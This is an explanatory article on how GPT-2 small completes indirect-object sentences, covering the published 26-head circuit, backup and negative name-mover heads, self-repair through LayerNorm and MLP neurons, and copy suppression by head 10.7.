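# Backup heads, negative heads and the incompleteness of the indirect-object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

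## The indirect-object task and the published circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A circuit is a small set of those parts that together produce one behaviour. One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced that completion to 26 of the model's components. Other researchers have since tested automated circuit-finding methods on the same task by counting how many of those 26 components each method finds.

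The published circuit is an odd reference standard. Eight of its attention heads do little until an experimenter disables three others, and then they take over the work of those three. Two more heads lower the score of the right answer. Later work has also found components that behave like the eight but are not included in the circuit.

### The model and the task

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding and then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, for a total of 144, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs read the residual stream and add their results back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the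 final position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary.

At each position, an attention head forms a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The match between query and key sets how much attention each position gets. The head then adds up the value vectors from these positions, weighted by attention, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. They also affect heads in later layers, since the output of a head in layer 7 becomes part of the input to a head in layer 9. Heads are usually named by layer and then head number, both counted from zero, so head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10. Some papers write this as L10H7.

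In the example sentence, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject (S). "John" appears twice, at positions labeled S1 and S2, and the model makes its prediction at the last word, "to", labeled END. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, using both orders of the names and filling in one-token first names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the IO name's logit minus the S name's. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the IO name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because logits are logarithmic. The IO name's average probability was 49%, since other words also receive some of the probability.

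The task is still in use, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) draws on a test pool of 100,000 such prompts. The model's baseline logit difference varies with the choice of sentences. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 50 sentences from one template and report a logit difference of 4.11. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, also used one template for their main experiments and report 2.57. A loss of half a point is therefore a larger share of the baseline in the second paper.

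### Removing a head, and tracing its direct effect

Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it, or overwriting its output, and measuring the change in the logit difference. Zero ablation of head 9.9 at the word "to", for example, sets the head's output there to zero. But later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant background, in which case zeroing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to Mary or John. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

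They used mean ablation instead, replacing the head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The average keeps what those sentences share, for instance that the head is passing on some name, but loses which name it was. They used three different names because every ordinary task sentence repeats one name. An average over ordinary sentences would therefore still contain information about the repetition, which the circuit depends on.

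Another option is to replace the head's output with its output on a single other sentence. Conmy and colleagues prefer this, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into internal states that no real text would produce. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT*, a paper on a software library for circuit research, that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods.

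All of these interventions mix two things together. Removing head 9.9 takes away what it adds to the output, but it also changes what the heads in layers 10 and 11 read, and they may respond. The direct effect of a head is the part that reaches the output without passing through any later head. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to isolate it. For head 9.9 the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the Mary and John sentence and on the Alice, Bob and Charlie sentence, and store every head's output from both runs.
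2. Run the Mary and John sentence again with all heads frozen at their stored outputs, except that head 9.9 gets its output from the other sentence. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record what arrives at a chosen receiver, here the final state of the residual stream.
4. Run the Mary and John sentence once more with the recorded value pasted into the receiver, and compare the logit difference with the original.

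Because the other heads were frozen in the second step, their outputs could not change in response. The receiver can also be the query input of a later head, in which case the same procedure measures how much an earlier head affects the later head's attention.

When the receiver was the model's output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the logit difference drop sharply. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 made it rise, so in the intact model those two heads reduce the preference for the right answer. The researchers then traced the circuit backwards, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that fed the ones they had just found.

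### Three steps to "Mary"

The circuit detects which name has occurred twice, shifts attention away from it, and then copies the remaining name.

The model detects the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there back to the first "John" and record its location. The model also obtains this information in two stages. Previous token heads at "went" record that the preceding word was "John", and induction heads at the second "John" then use that record to attend to "went". In other text, induction heads help the model continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Here, their output indicates the position of the first "John".

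Wang and colleagues tested what these heads pass on by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the position information reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as intervening directly on the next class of heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on mostly the position of the repeated name and very little about which name it is.

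At "to", the S-inhibition heads place about half their attention on the second "John" and write information about it into the residual stream. The copying heads use this information in their queries and so attend less to "John". The information includes two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Inverting only the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while inverting only the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Inverting both reduced it to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

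The primary name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, do the copying. They attend from the token "to" to the IO name, with an average attention of 0.59, and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the model's early representation of a name and passed it through each head's weights as though the head were attending to that name alone. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

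Sorted by class, the published circuit is as follows.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token (3) | 0.1, 0.10*, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token (2) | 2.2, 4.11 | Store at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Induction (4) | 5.5, 5.8*, 5.9*, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition (4) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
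| Primary name mover (3) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Backup name mover (8) | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over the copying when the primary name movers are gone |
| Negative name mover (2) | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The asterisks mark what Wang and colleagues call fuzzy heads, whose attention is spread more loosely than that of others in their class. The list covers only attention heads, but the MLPs also matter. When the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first layer's, the logit difference dropped to −1.1.

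### Sixteen heads, 26 heads and the ones on neither list

The published circuit includes more than the three-step mechanism. Wang and colleagues also discovered the backup and negative heads, and they included all ten of them in the circuit.

The three-step account does not depend on those ten heads. The researchers also built a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, and ablated everything else. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. On that test alone, the extra heads seem unnecessary. The reason to keep them is that when heads are removed from both the circuit and the model, the 13-head circuit is more likely to stop matching the model.

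The 13 heads and the three fuzzy heads make up the 16 core heads, which are all the heads on the published list that are neither backup nor negative. Wang and colleagues included the fuzzy heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) because a separate experiment found that they influence the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

Some heads that compensate for missing name movers are on neither list. Gong and colleagues searched the intact model for heads that attend to the IO name and copy names but contribute little to the output. They found five, of which three were already among the eight published backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were not. After the researchers removed the primary name movers, the five heads together increased their contribution more than comparable heads did. This is good evidence that the group compensates, but weaker evidence that 11.1 or 11.6 does so individually. There was little reason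 to think the published list of eight was complete, since Wang and colleagues included only heads whose effect exceeded a 2% cutoff and that were not already in another class, a choice they called arbitrary.

A head missing from the published list is not necessarily a hidden backup. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm goes through the connections between components and prunes each one whose removal barely changes the output. With a permissive threshold, it kept heads 9.2 and 11.11, which are not on the published list, along with many others. The researchers treated these as extraneous, and the result does not show that the two heads compensate for anything.

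Later papers do not all use the same list of heads, so a reader who sees "the IOI circuit" in a table of results has to check which heads it covers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts all 26 heads as correct. When Gong and colleagues describe the roles in their experiments, they name six of the seven classes, omitting the negative name movers. When they score methods, they count only the eight backup heads as correct.

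### Precision, recall and ROC-AUC

Suppose a model has six heads and the reference list contains three of them, A, B and C. A discovery method ranks the six from most to least important as A, B, X, Y, C, Z. A researcher who keeps the top four gets A, B, X and Y.

Precision is the share of the method's findings that are on the list, which here is two of four, or 50%. Recall is the share of the list that the method found, which is two of three, or 67%. Both figures depend on how many of the top-ranked heads the researcher counts as findings. Counting only the top two would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 67%.

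ROC-AUC does not require a cut because it measures the quality of the whole ranking. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of unlisted heads wrongly included as the cut moves down the ranking, and AUC is the area under the curve. That area equals the chance that a randomly chosen listed head ranks above a randomly chosen unlisted one. In the toy example, A and B each rank above all three unlisted heads and C ranks above only Z, so seven of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.78. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

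The precision expected from random guessing depends on how many of the candidate heads are correct. *Beyond Patching* notes that it is 26 out of 144, or 0.18, for the published circuit. It is below 0.06 for the ranking by Gong and colleagues, in which eight of the 141 candidates are backups.

Published comparisons use different measures. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports recall, the percentage of the original circuit's nodes that each method recovers, at several circuit sizes. *IBCircuit* (2026) counts nodes in the reference circuit as positive and all others as negative, then plots the ROC curve. Conmy and colleagues mostly scored connections instead of heads, after expanding the published circuit into 1,041 connections. Against that reference, ACDC reached a ROC-AUC of 0.869 when it replaced activations with values from other sentences. With the same model, task and reference circuit, replacing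 activations with zeros gave 0.539, barely better than guessing.

In one run, ACDC returned nine heads, all on the published list, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 35%. The same method can score quite differently depending on the reference list. A run that returned exactly the 16 core heads would have 100% recall against a list of those 16 and 62% against the published 26. If it also returned heads 11.1 and 11.6, which are on neither list, its precision would fall to 89% against either one, even if both heads do act as backups.

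## Backup name movers: how they take over, and why

### Removing all three name movers

Most classes in the published circuit contain several heads that do much the same job, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether they had overlooked other copies of the name movers. They knocked out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together by mean ablation. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 points from the usual 3.56, although one would expect the model to lose most of its preference for "Mary" without these heads. Gong and colleagues repeated the removal on their own sentences in 2026 and found a somewhat larger loss, 0.28 out of 2.57, but the model still clearly favoured the right name.

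To find out what was now writing "Mary", Wang and colleagues kept the three name movers disabled and used path patching again to measure each remaining head's direct effect. Heads that had helped only slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors. The two negative heads pushed less strongly against the right answer than before, and 10.7 even gave it a small boost.

The model therefore recovered because some heads copied more and others suppressed less. Researchers call both changes self-repair, because later components make up for a missing earlier one by changing their output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. Most of the rest came from heads that did almost nothing in the intact model.

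The 5% figure measures how much of the model's preference for "Mary" disappeared when the three name movers were removed. It doesn't show what fraction of their direct contribution other heads replaced, because the three heads were never the only source of that preference. Calculating that fraction also requires knowing how much they contributed directly before their removal.

### How the list of eight came about

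In the main text of their paper, Wang and colleagues describe the backup name movers as the eight heads with the highest direct influence on the logit difference after the knockout. The appendix gives a more exact rule, a 2% cut-off that they admit is arbitrary, applied only to heads in no other class. The rule excluded the S-inhibition heads, which also had a positive direct effect after the knockout. They add that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

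The cut-off applies to the size of a head's effect after the knockout, not to how much the effect has grown. A head that contributed 3% both before and after the knockout would pass, although it had not taken over anything, while a head that rose from zero to 1.5% would fail.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds its output, so removing the name movers cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 read, where they attend or what they write. Their measured effect on the answer can still change, because the later MLPs and the final normalization process their output in a different context. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the removal of 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0, while those in layer 11 can respond to the removal of any of the three.

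### What each of the eight does

Wang and colleagues examined where the eight backup heads attend and which names they write, and found that only four behave like ordinary name movers. The table describes the heads and includes results from another experiment, in which the researchers ran the 26-head circuit with every other head ablated. With the three primary name movers also ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 2.11. The researchers then removed six of the backups one after another, in the order 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7, lowering it to 0.81.

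| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Fall in the circuit's logit difference on removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.23 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.12 |
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | 0.04* |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copies both | 0.16 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copies both | 0.04* |
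| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John", and mostly copies it | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John"; the descriptions of its output conflict | 0.14 |

For the two values with an asterisk, the researchers had removed the negative heads as well as the other name movers. Each value depends on which heads were already gone, and a head removed late may already have been compensating for those removed earlier, so the values don't rank the heads.

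The largest fall came from head 11.2, which is surprising because it mostly copies the wrong name. This is probably because the descriptions and the falls refer to different states of the model. According to the main text, Wang and colleagues examined the heads' behaviour before the knockout. Head 11.2 is in layer 11, so it can respond to changes in all three name movers, and its attention may well move towards "Mary" once they are knocked out. This is an inference, because the descriptions do not cover where 11.2 attends after the knockout.

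The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about head 9.7. According to the main text, 9.7 seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John", which would raise the score of the wrong name. According to the appendix, it attends to the second "John" and writes negatively, which would lower that score and so help "Mary". The appendix version fits the other evidence better. Wang and colleagues picked the backups from heads with a positive effect on the logit difference, and removing 9.7 made the logit difference fall. Changed attention may explain 11.2, but it cannot explain 9.7, whose attention cannot react to the name movers. If the appendix is right, though, 9.7 is hardly a name mover, because it helps by suppressing "John" instead of copying "Mary".

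### What keeps the backups idle

In 2022, Wang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why or how backup heads take over from the name movers. A year later, McDougall and colleagues explained part of the mechanism. The name movers' output reduces the attention that backup heads pay to the name being copied.

They found this by calculating directly with the model's weights. They took 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary and passed the model's early representation of each name through a name mover's output weights, which gives roughly what that head writes when it copies the name. They used the result as the query input of a head in layer 10 or 11 and checked how well the query matched the keys for the names. They then ranked the matching pairs, in which the copied name and the key name are the same, against the mismatched ones. A rank near 1 means that the later head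 attends to the name that a name mover has just copied, and a rank near 141 means that it avoids that name.

The negative heads turned out to attend more to a name that a name mover has copied, and the backup heads less. Since negative heads lower the score of the name they attend to while backups raise it, both differences make the model more robust to the loss of a name mover. In the example sentence, it works like this:

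1. Head 9.9 attends to "Mary" and adds its output to the residual stream at the word "to".
2. Head 10.10 reads that stream to form its query. What 9.9 has written there weakens the match with "Mary", so 10.10 attends to her name less and copies it only weakly.
3. When an experimenter ablates 9.9, the weakening disappears. Head 10.10 now attends more to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

Head 10.10 performs the same calculation whether or not a head is missing, but on a different input, so no part of the model has to detect that the head is gone.

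It is less clear which part of the name movers' output has this effect. The obvious candidate is the part along the unembedding vector for "Mary". Each token has an unembedding vector, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's score when a component writes along it. A later head could use a strong signal in the "Mary" direction to detect that earlier heads had already copied the name, as the negative heads do.

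McDougall and colleagues tested whether the "Mary" direction in the earlier heads' output keeps the backups idle. They split that output into a part along the "Mary" direction and a part perpendicular to it, then altered what the later heads received in their queries. Removing the "Mary" part should have made the backups start copying, but it changed most backup heads' contribution very little.

In another experiment, the researchers added varying amounts of head 9.9's output to the input from which a later backup head forms its query. Adding more of the full output made the backup heads attend less to "Mary", but adding more of only the part along the "Mary" direction did not consistently have this effect. The signal that suppresses the backup heads therefore lies mostly in the part perpendicular to that direction, and the researchers write that they do not know what this part represents.

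In the weights, the effect depends on whether the copied name matches the attended one, so the perpendicular part probably carries information about which name a head has copied. If so, it encodes the name in a different form from the one the model uses to output it. This is a guess from the weights, and the calculation leaves out everything else that feeds into a backup head's query in a real sentence.

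In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found evidence that backups and name movers respond to the same input. They gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. So the input that makes a name mover copy is enough to make a backup copy too, as long as nothing in between cancels it. The experiment cannot show that the name movers alone do the cancelling, because it is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP between the name movers' input and the backups' input.

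### LayerNorm rescaling

A model can also make up for a missing head without any later head changing its attention. Rushing and Nanda looked for such effects in ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and a million tokens of The Pile, the text it was trained on. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the correct next token's logit. They define self-repair as this change minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, something else has supplied the other 0.3.

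A typical head matters for only a small share of tokens, so for many comparisons the researchers kept only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair in later layers across several model families and sizes. It was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with a large direct effect, there was no clear relation between how much the head contributed and how much removing it worsened the prediction.

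Some of this repair came from LayerNorm, a normalization step that most descriptions of circuits leave out. Before the model converts the final residual stream into logits, LayerNorm divides it by a number S proportional to the vector's length. A head that favours the correct token usually writes in a direction similar to that of the other components favouring it, and removing its output makes the vector shorter. The divisor then shrinks to a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the vector gets scaled up. If nothing else responds to the removal, the change in the correct token's logit is

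(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term then adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. Because of this 2% rescaling, the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Pythia models run each layer's MLP in parallel with its attention heads, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head, and any self-repair of that head must come from the normalization. Zeroing a last-layer head could raise the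 correct token's logit even when the head had been helping to predict that token.

Averaged over many layers, LayerNorm compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The researchers limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100% before averaging, because the raw ratios were often extreme. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

LayerNorm probably matters less for the hand-off between name movers and backups. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can enlarge an existing preference for "Mary" over "John" but cannot create one. Its effect is also proportional to the quantity being measured, so a factor of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. Removing three name movers at once might change the factor by more than 2%, and LayerNorm's share of the compensation on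 this task has to be measured. On a true-or-false task where the measure is also a difference between two answers, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

### Neurons that cancel less

MLPs compensate for removed heads in another way. Some of their neurons routinely cancel part of what earlier heads write. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving a net gain of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It resembles what the negative heads in GPT-2 small do when the name movers are removed.

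They studied it in detail by removing a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that MLP compensated most for the loss, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Usually, this neuron lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less once the head was gone. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the score, so the cancelling effect is visible only when its neurons are examined individually.

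A few neurons could account for much of the repair on any one token. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied between texts. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out.

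A fixed list of backup neurons to go with the eight backup heads would therefore be hard to compile. A researcher could list the neurons that compensate on Mary-and-John sentences, but this evidence gives little reason to expect the same neurons to compensate in other text. The published circuit includes only attention heads, so this problem does not arise for it.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

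Wang and colleagues did not know whether compensation occurred beyond their one model and task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named it after the monster of Greek myth that grows new heads when it loses one.

They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the intact model's most likely next token. They then ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effects of the later layers again. The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in those later layers' direct effects. In most layers and on most prompts, the total damage from ablating a layer was smaller than that layer's direct effect. One would expect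 it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and can also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one.

In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This looks like a larger version of the name movers and their backups. Ablation also affected the MLPs in late layers, many of which lowered the top token's score in the intact model and lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that token was ablated.

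In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The paper also reports that, for layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect predicts 92% of the variation in later layers' direct effects. This second figure measures how regular the response was, and a very regular response can still restore only a fraction of the loss.

When layer 23 was ablated, almost all the response came from the MLPs. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. So the most regular compensation came from reduced suppression, which is closer to the behavior of the negative heads than to that of the backups. Because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, each with many heads, their results do not identify individual backup heads or show whether the same ones respond on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda had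 expected removing single heads to give cleaner results than removing whole layers, but found that it did not.

### Did dropout produce the backups?

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that a network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. If dropout sometimes disrupts a name mover's output during training, the model benefits from having another head that can copy the name.

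McGrath and colleagues trained their Chinchilla model without dropout or related techniques that randomly skip whole layers. The model still showed self-repair, which they write disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes it. McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying, which are involved in self-repair, in Pythia models. These models were also trained without dropout, although the effect was weaker than in GPT-2 small.

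These results show that a model can develop self-repair without dropout, but dropout may still have made the backups in GPT-2 small stronger or more numerous. The Chinchilla model differs from GPT-2 small in size, training data and architecture as well as in dropout, and McGrath and colleagues tested it on a different task. A more direct test would be to train two copies of GPT-2 small, one with dropout and one without, and repeat the name mover knockout on both. If backups were equally strong in both, dropout could be ruled out for this case as well.

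The benefit of backup heads is harder to explain in a model trained without dropout. Nobody ablates the model's heads in normal use, so the ability to cope with ablation seems a waste of parameters, as McGrath and colleagues point out. They suggest that training might sometimes break a component by accident. A parameter update that improves one prediction could damage a head needed for others, and a network with some redundancy would suffer less from such damage. They call this accidental breakage natural dropout and stress that the idea is a conjecture.

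### Heads with other work to do

The backup heads may have jobs of their own in other text. They are nearly idle on sentences about Mary and John, but such sentences are a tiny part of what GPT-2 small was trained on. Wang and colleagues noted that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant components, but that components can easily look redundant to a researcher who studies only one narrow task. When they ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, most of the primary and backup name movers helped to predict the next token. Rushing and Nanda reported that backup heads sometimes move names themselves in more general text. If so, training on that text might teach a head to copy names, and the head could then take over when an experimenter removes the usual name movers, without having been trained as a backup.

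Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and each layer adjusts it to improve that guess. Several heads in different layers can perform the same task, such as copying a name. When the context calls for copying, an early head copies the name and leaves a signal that prevents later heads from copying it again. If that early head is removed, the signal is missing but the context still calls for copying, so the next capable head copies the name.

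This fits what McDougall and colleagues found about the backups' attention. Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads whose output reduces their own activity. They added a head's output to its own input and ran the head again. One head in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, contributed less to the correct token as they added more of its output. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two effects. A head that contributes less after receiving its own output may be writing something that works as a "done" signal.

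There is also evidence against the hypothesis, at least as a description of the whole model. The researchers informally observed that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. The S-inhibition heads also fit the hypothesis poorly, because they help only when other heads have located the repeated name and the name movers use their output. This is more like a sequence of steps that depend on each other than a series of improvements to a guess. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be so basic that particular heads always do them, or too complicated for several heads to do interchangeably. Copying a name may have backups because it requires little more than attending to the name and writing it out.

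### A switch or a steady pull

In an October 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues argued that compensation in real models comes from a later component that opposes an earlier one all the time. On their account, ablating the earlier component only removes what the later one was opposing. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that switches on when another fails. McGrath and colleagues used a simple model of this kind to illustrate self-repair, in which a second component outputs nothing while the first is working and replaces its output completely when it is not.

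A normal ablation cannot distinguish the two, because it compares only two states, with and without the head. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of an earlier component gradually. They worked mainly with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as the same sentence with a wrong name. The researchers defined the neuron's normal value as a dose of 1, its value on the partner statement as −1 and the midpoint as 0. At each dose, they measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict.

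A switch would give a flat response that suddenly rises at some dose. The responses they found were close to straight lines:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose.

A component with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more as the earlier signal gets weaker. For example, a head with a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1, so it looks idle, but it contributes 0.5 at a dose of 0. Someone who measured only these two points would conclude that the head had switched on, although it was following the same line throughout.

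Of the 81 later components that the intervention could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two intermediate doses they had held back. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence for a gradual response within the normal range of activity, though, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not rule out some other smooth curve. Beyond that range, the response levelled off.

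They also tried the approach on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task. Their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven followed the linear rule, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with the mechanism McDougall and colleagues describe, in which a name mover's output constantly lowers the backups' attention to a name. However, the sample is small, and the other three heads did not follow the rule.

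If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the question about the backups' origin is why training produces heads that respond negatively to each other's output, not why a model would prepare for the loss of a name mover. Their preprint traces part of the answer to the weights but does not explain how the weights came to be that way. The slope tended to be larger when the directions a later component reads more closely matched the direction the earlier neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This measure predicts the size of the slope but not its sign, so it cannot distinguish a component that counteracts the earlier signal from one that reinforces it.

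Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the ablations may produce some of the noise. Replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from other text corresponds to a different dose on every prompt, so even a perfectly regular response would look erratic. They have shown this for matched pairs of true and false statements, where the dose is clearly defined. Rushing and Nanda measured the variation in ordinary text, which usually has no matching partner from which to define a dose.

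## Negative name movers and copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are called negative name movers because they attend to "Mary", the right answer, at the word "to", but lower its score instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues checked whether they do this to names in general by repeating their copying test with the sign of each head's output reversed. The name a negative name mover attended to was then among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. This means that, without the reversal, these heads usually lower the score of the name they attend to more than that of almost any other token.

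Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so confident mistakes incur large penalties. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible names, raising the probability of "Mary" from 90% to 99% lowers the penalty by about 0.10 when "Mary" is right but adds 2.30 when "John" is. The extra confidence reduces the average penalty only if "Mary" is right more than about 96% of the time.

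On this task the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, so hedging would do more harm than good here, and any benefit would have to come from other text. The guess about hedging also doesn't explain how the two heads select which name's logit to lower.

### Copy suppression in ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues looked for the answer in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and concentrated on head 10.7. They found that it mostly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat. They call this copy suppression, and illustrate it with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

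1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. Here they predict "love" again.
2. At the word "and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes against "love", which lowers that token's score.

The right continuation is "war", so suppressing "love" improves the prediction. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which also appeared earlier, and head 10.7 suppresses it in the same way. Here "Mary" is correct, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's choice.

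To see how often this happens, the researchers mean-ablated 10.7 and sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the same token from the text was among the earlier layers' ten most likely predictions, the two tokens 10.7 attended to most, and the ten tokens whose scores 10.7 lowered most. In one passage, about millions of Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the incorrect prediction after the second "Adobe" was another "Adobe".

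The 80% figure describes the cases in which head 10.7 helps most, which may not be typical. The head's overall benefit is also small. Removing its direct effect raised the model's average loss (about 3.03) by 0.0102, and removing only its effects through later components raised it by 0.0016. McDougall and colleagues focused on explaining the direct effect because it accounted for most of the benefit.

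### What the weights of 10.7 show

If head 10.7 suppresses copying in general, this should be visible in its weights without testing it on particular sentences. McDougall and colleagues examined the two combinations of weight matrices that control where the head attends and what it writes, for every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary of about 50,000.

For the writing step, they calculated

unembedding × output-value matrix of 10.7 × early representation of the attended token.

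The early representation is the first MLP's output for the token's embedding. The output-value matrix turns it into what head 10.7 would write if it attended only to that token. The unembedding then converts this into a change in the score of every token in the vocabulary. Repeating the calculation for every attended token gives a square table with one column per attended token. The diagonal entries show how attending to a token changes that same token's score.

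The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative entries in 84.7% of the columns and in the lowest 5% of entries in 98.9% of them. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

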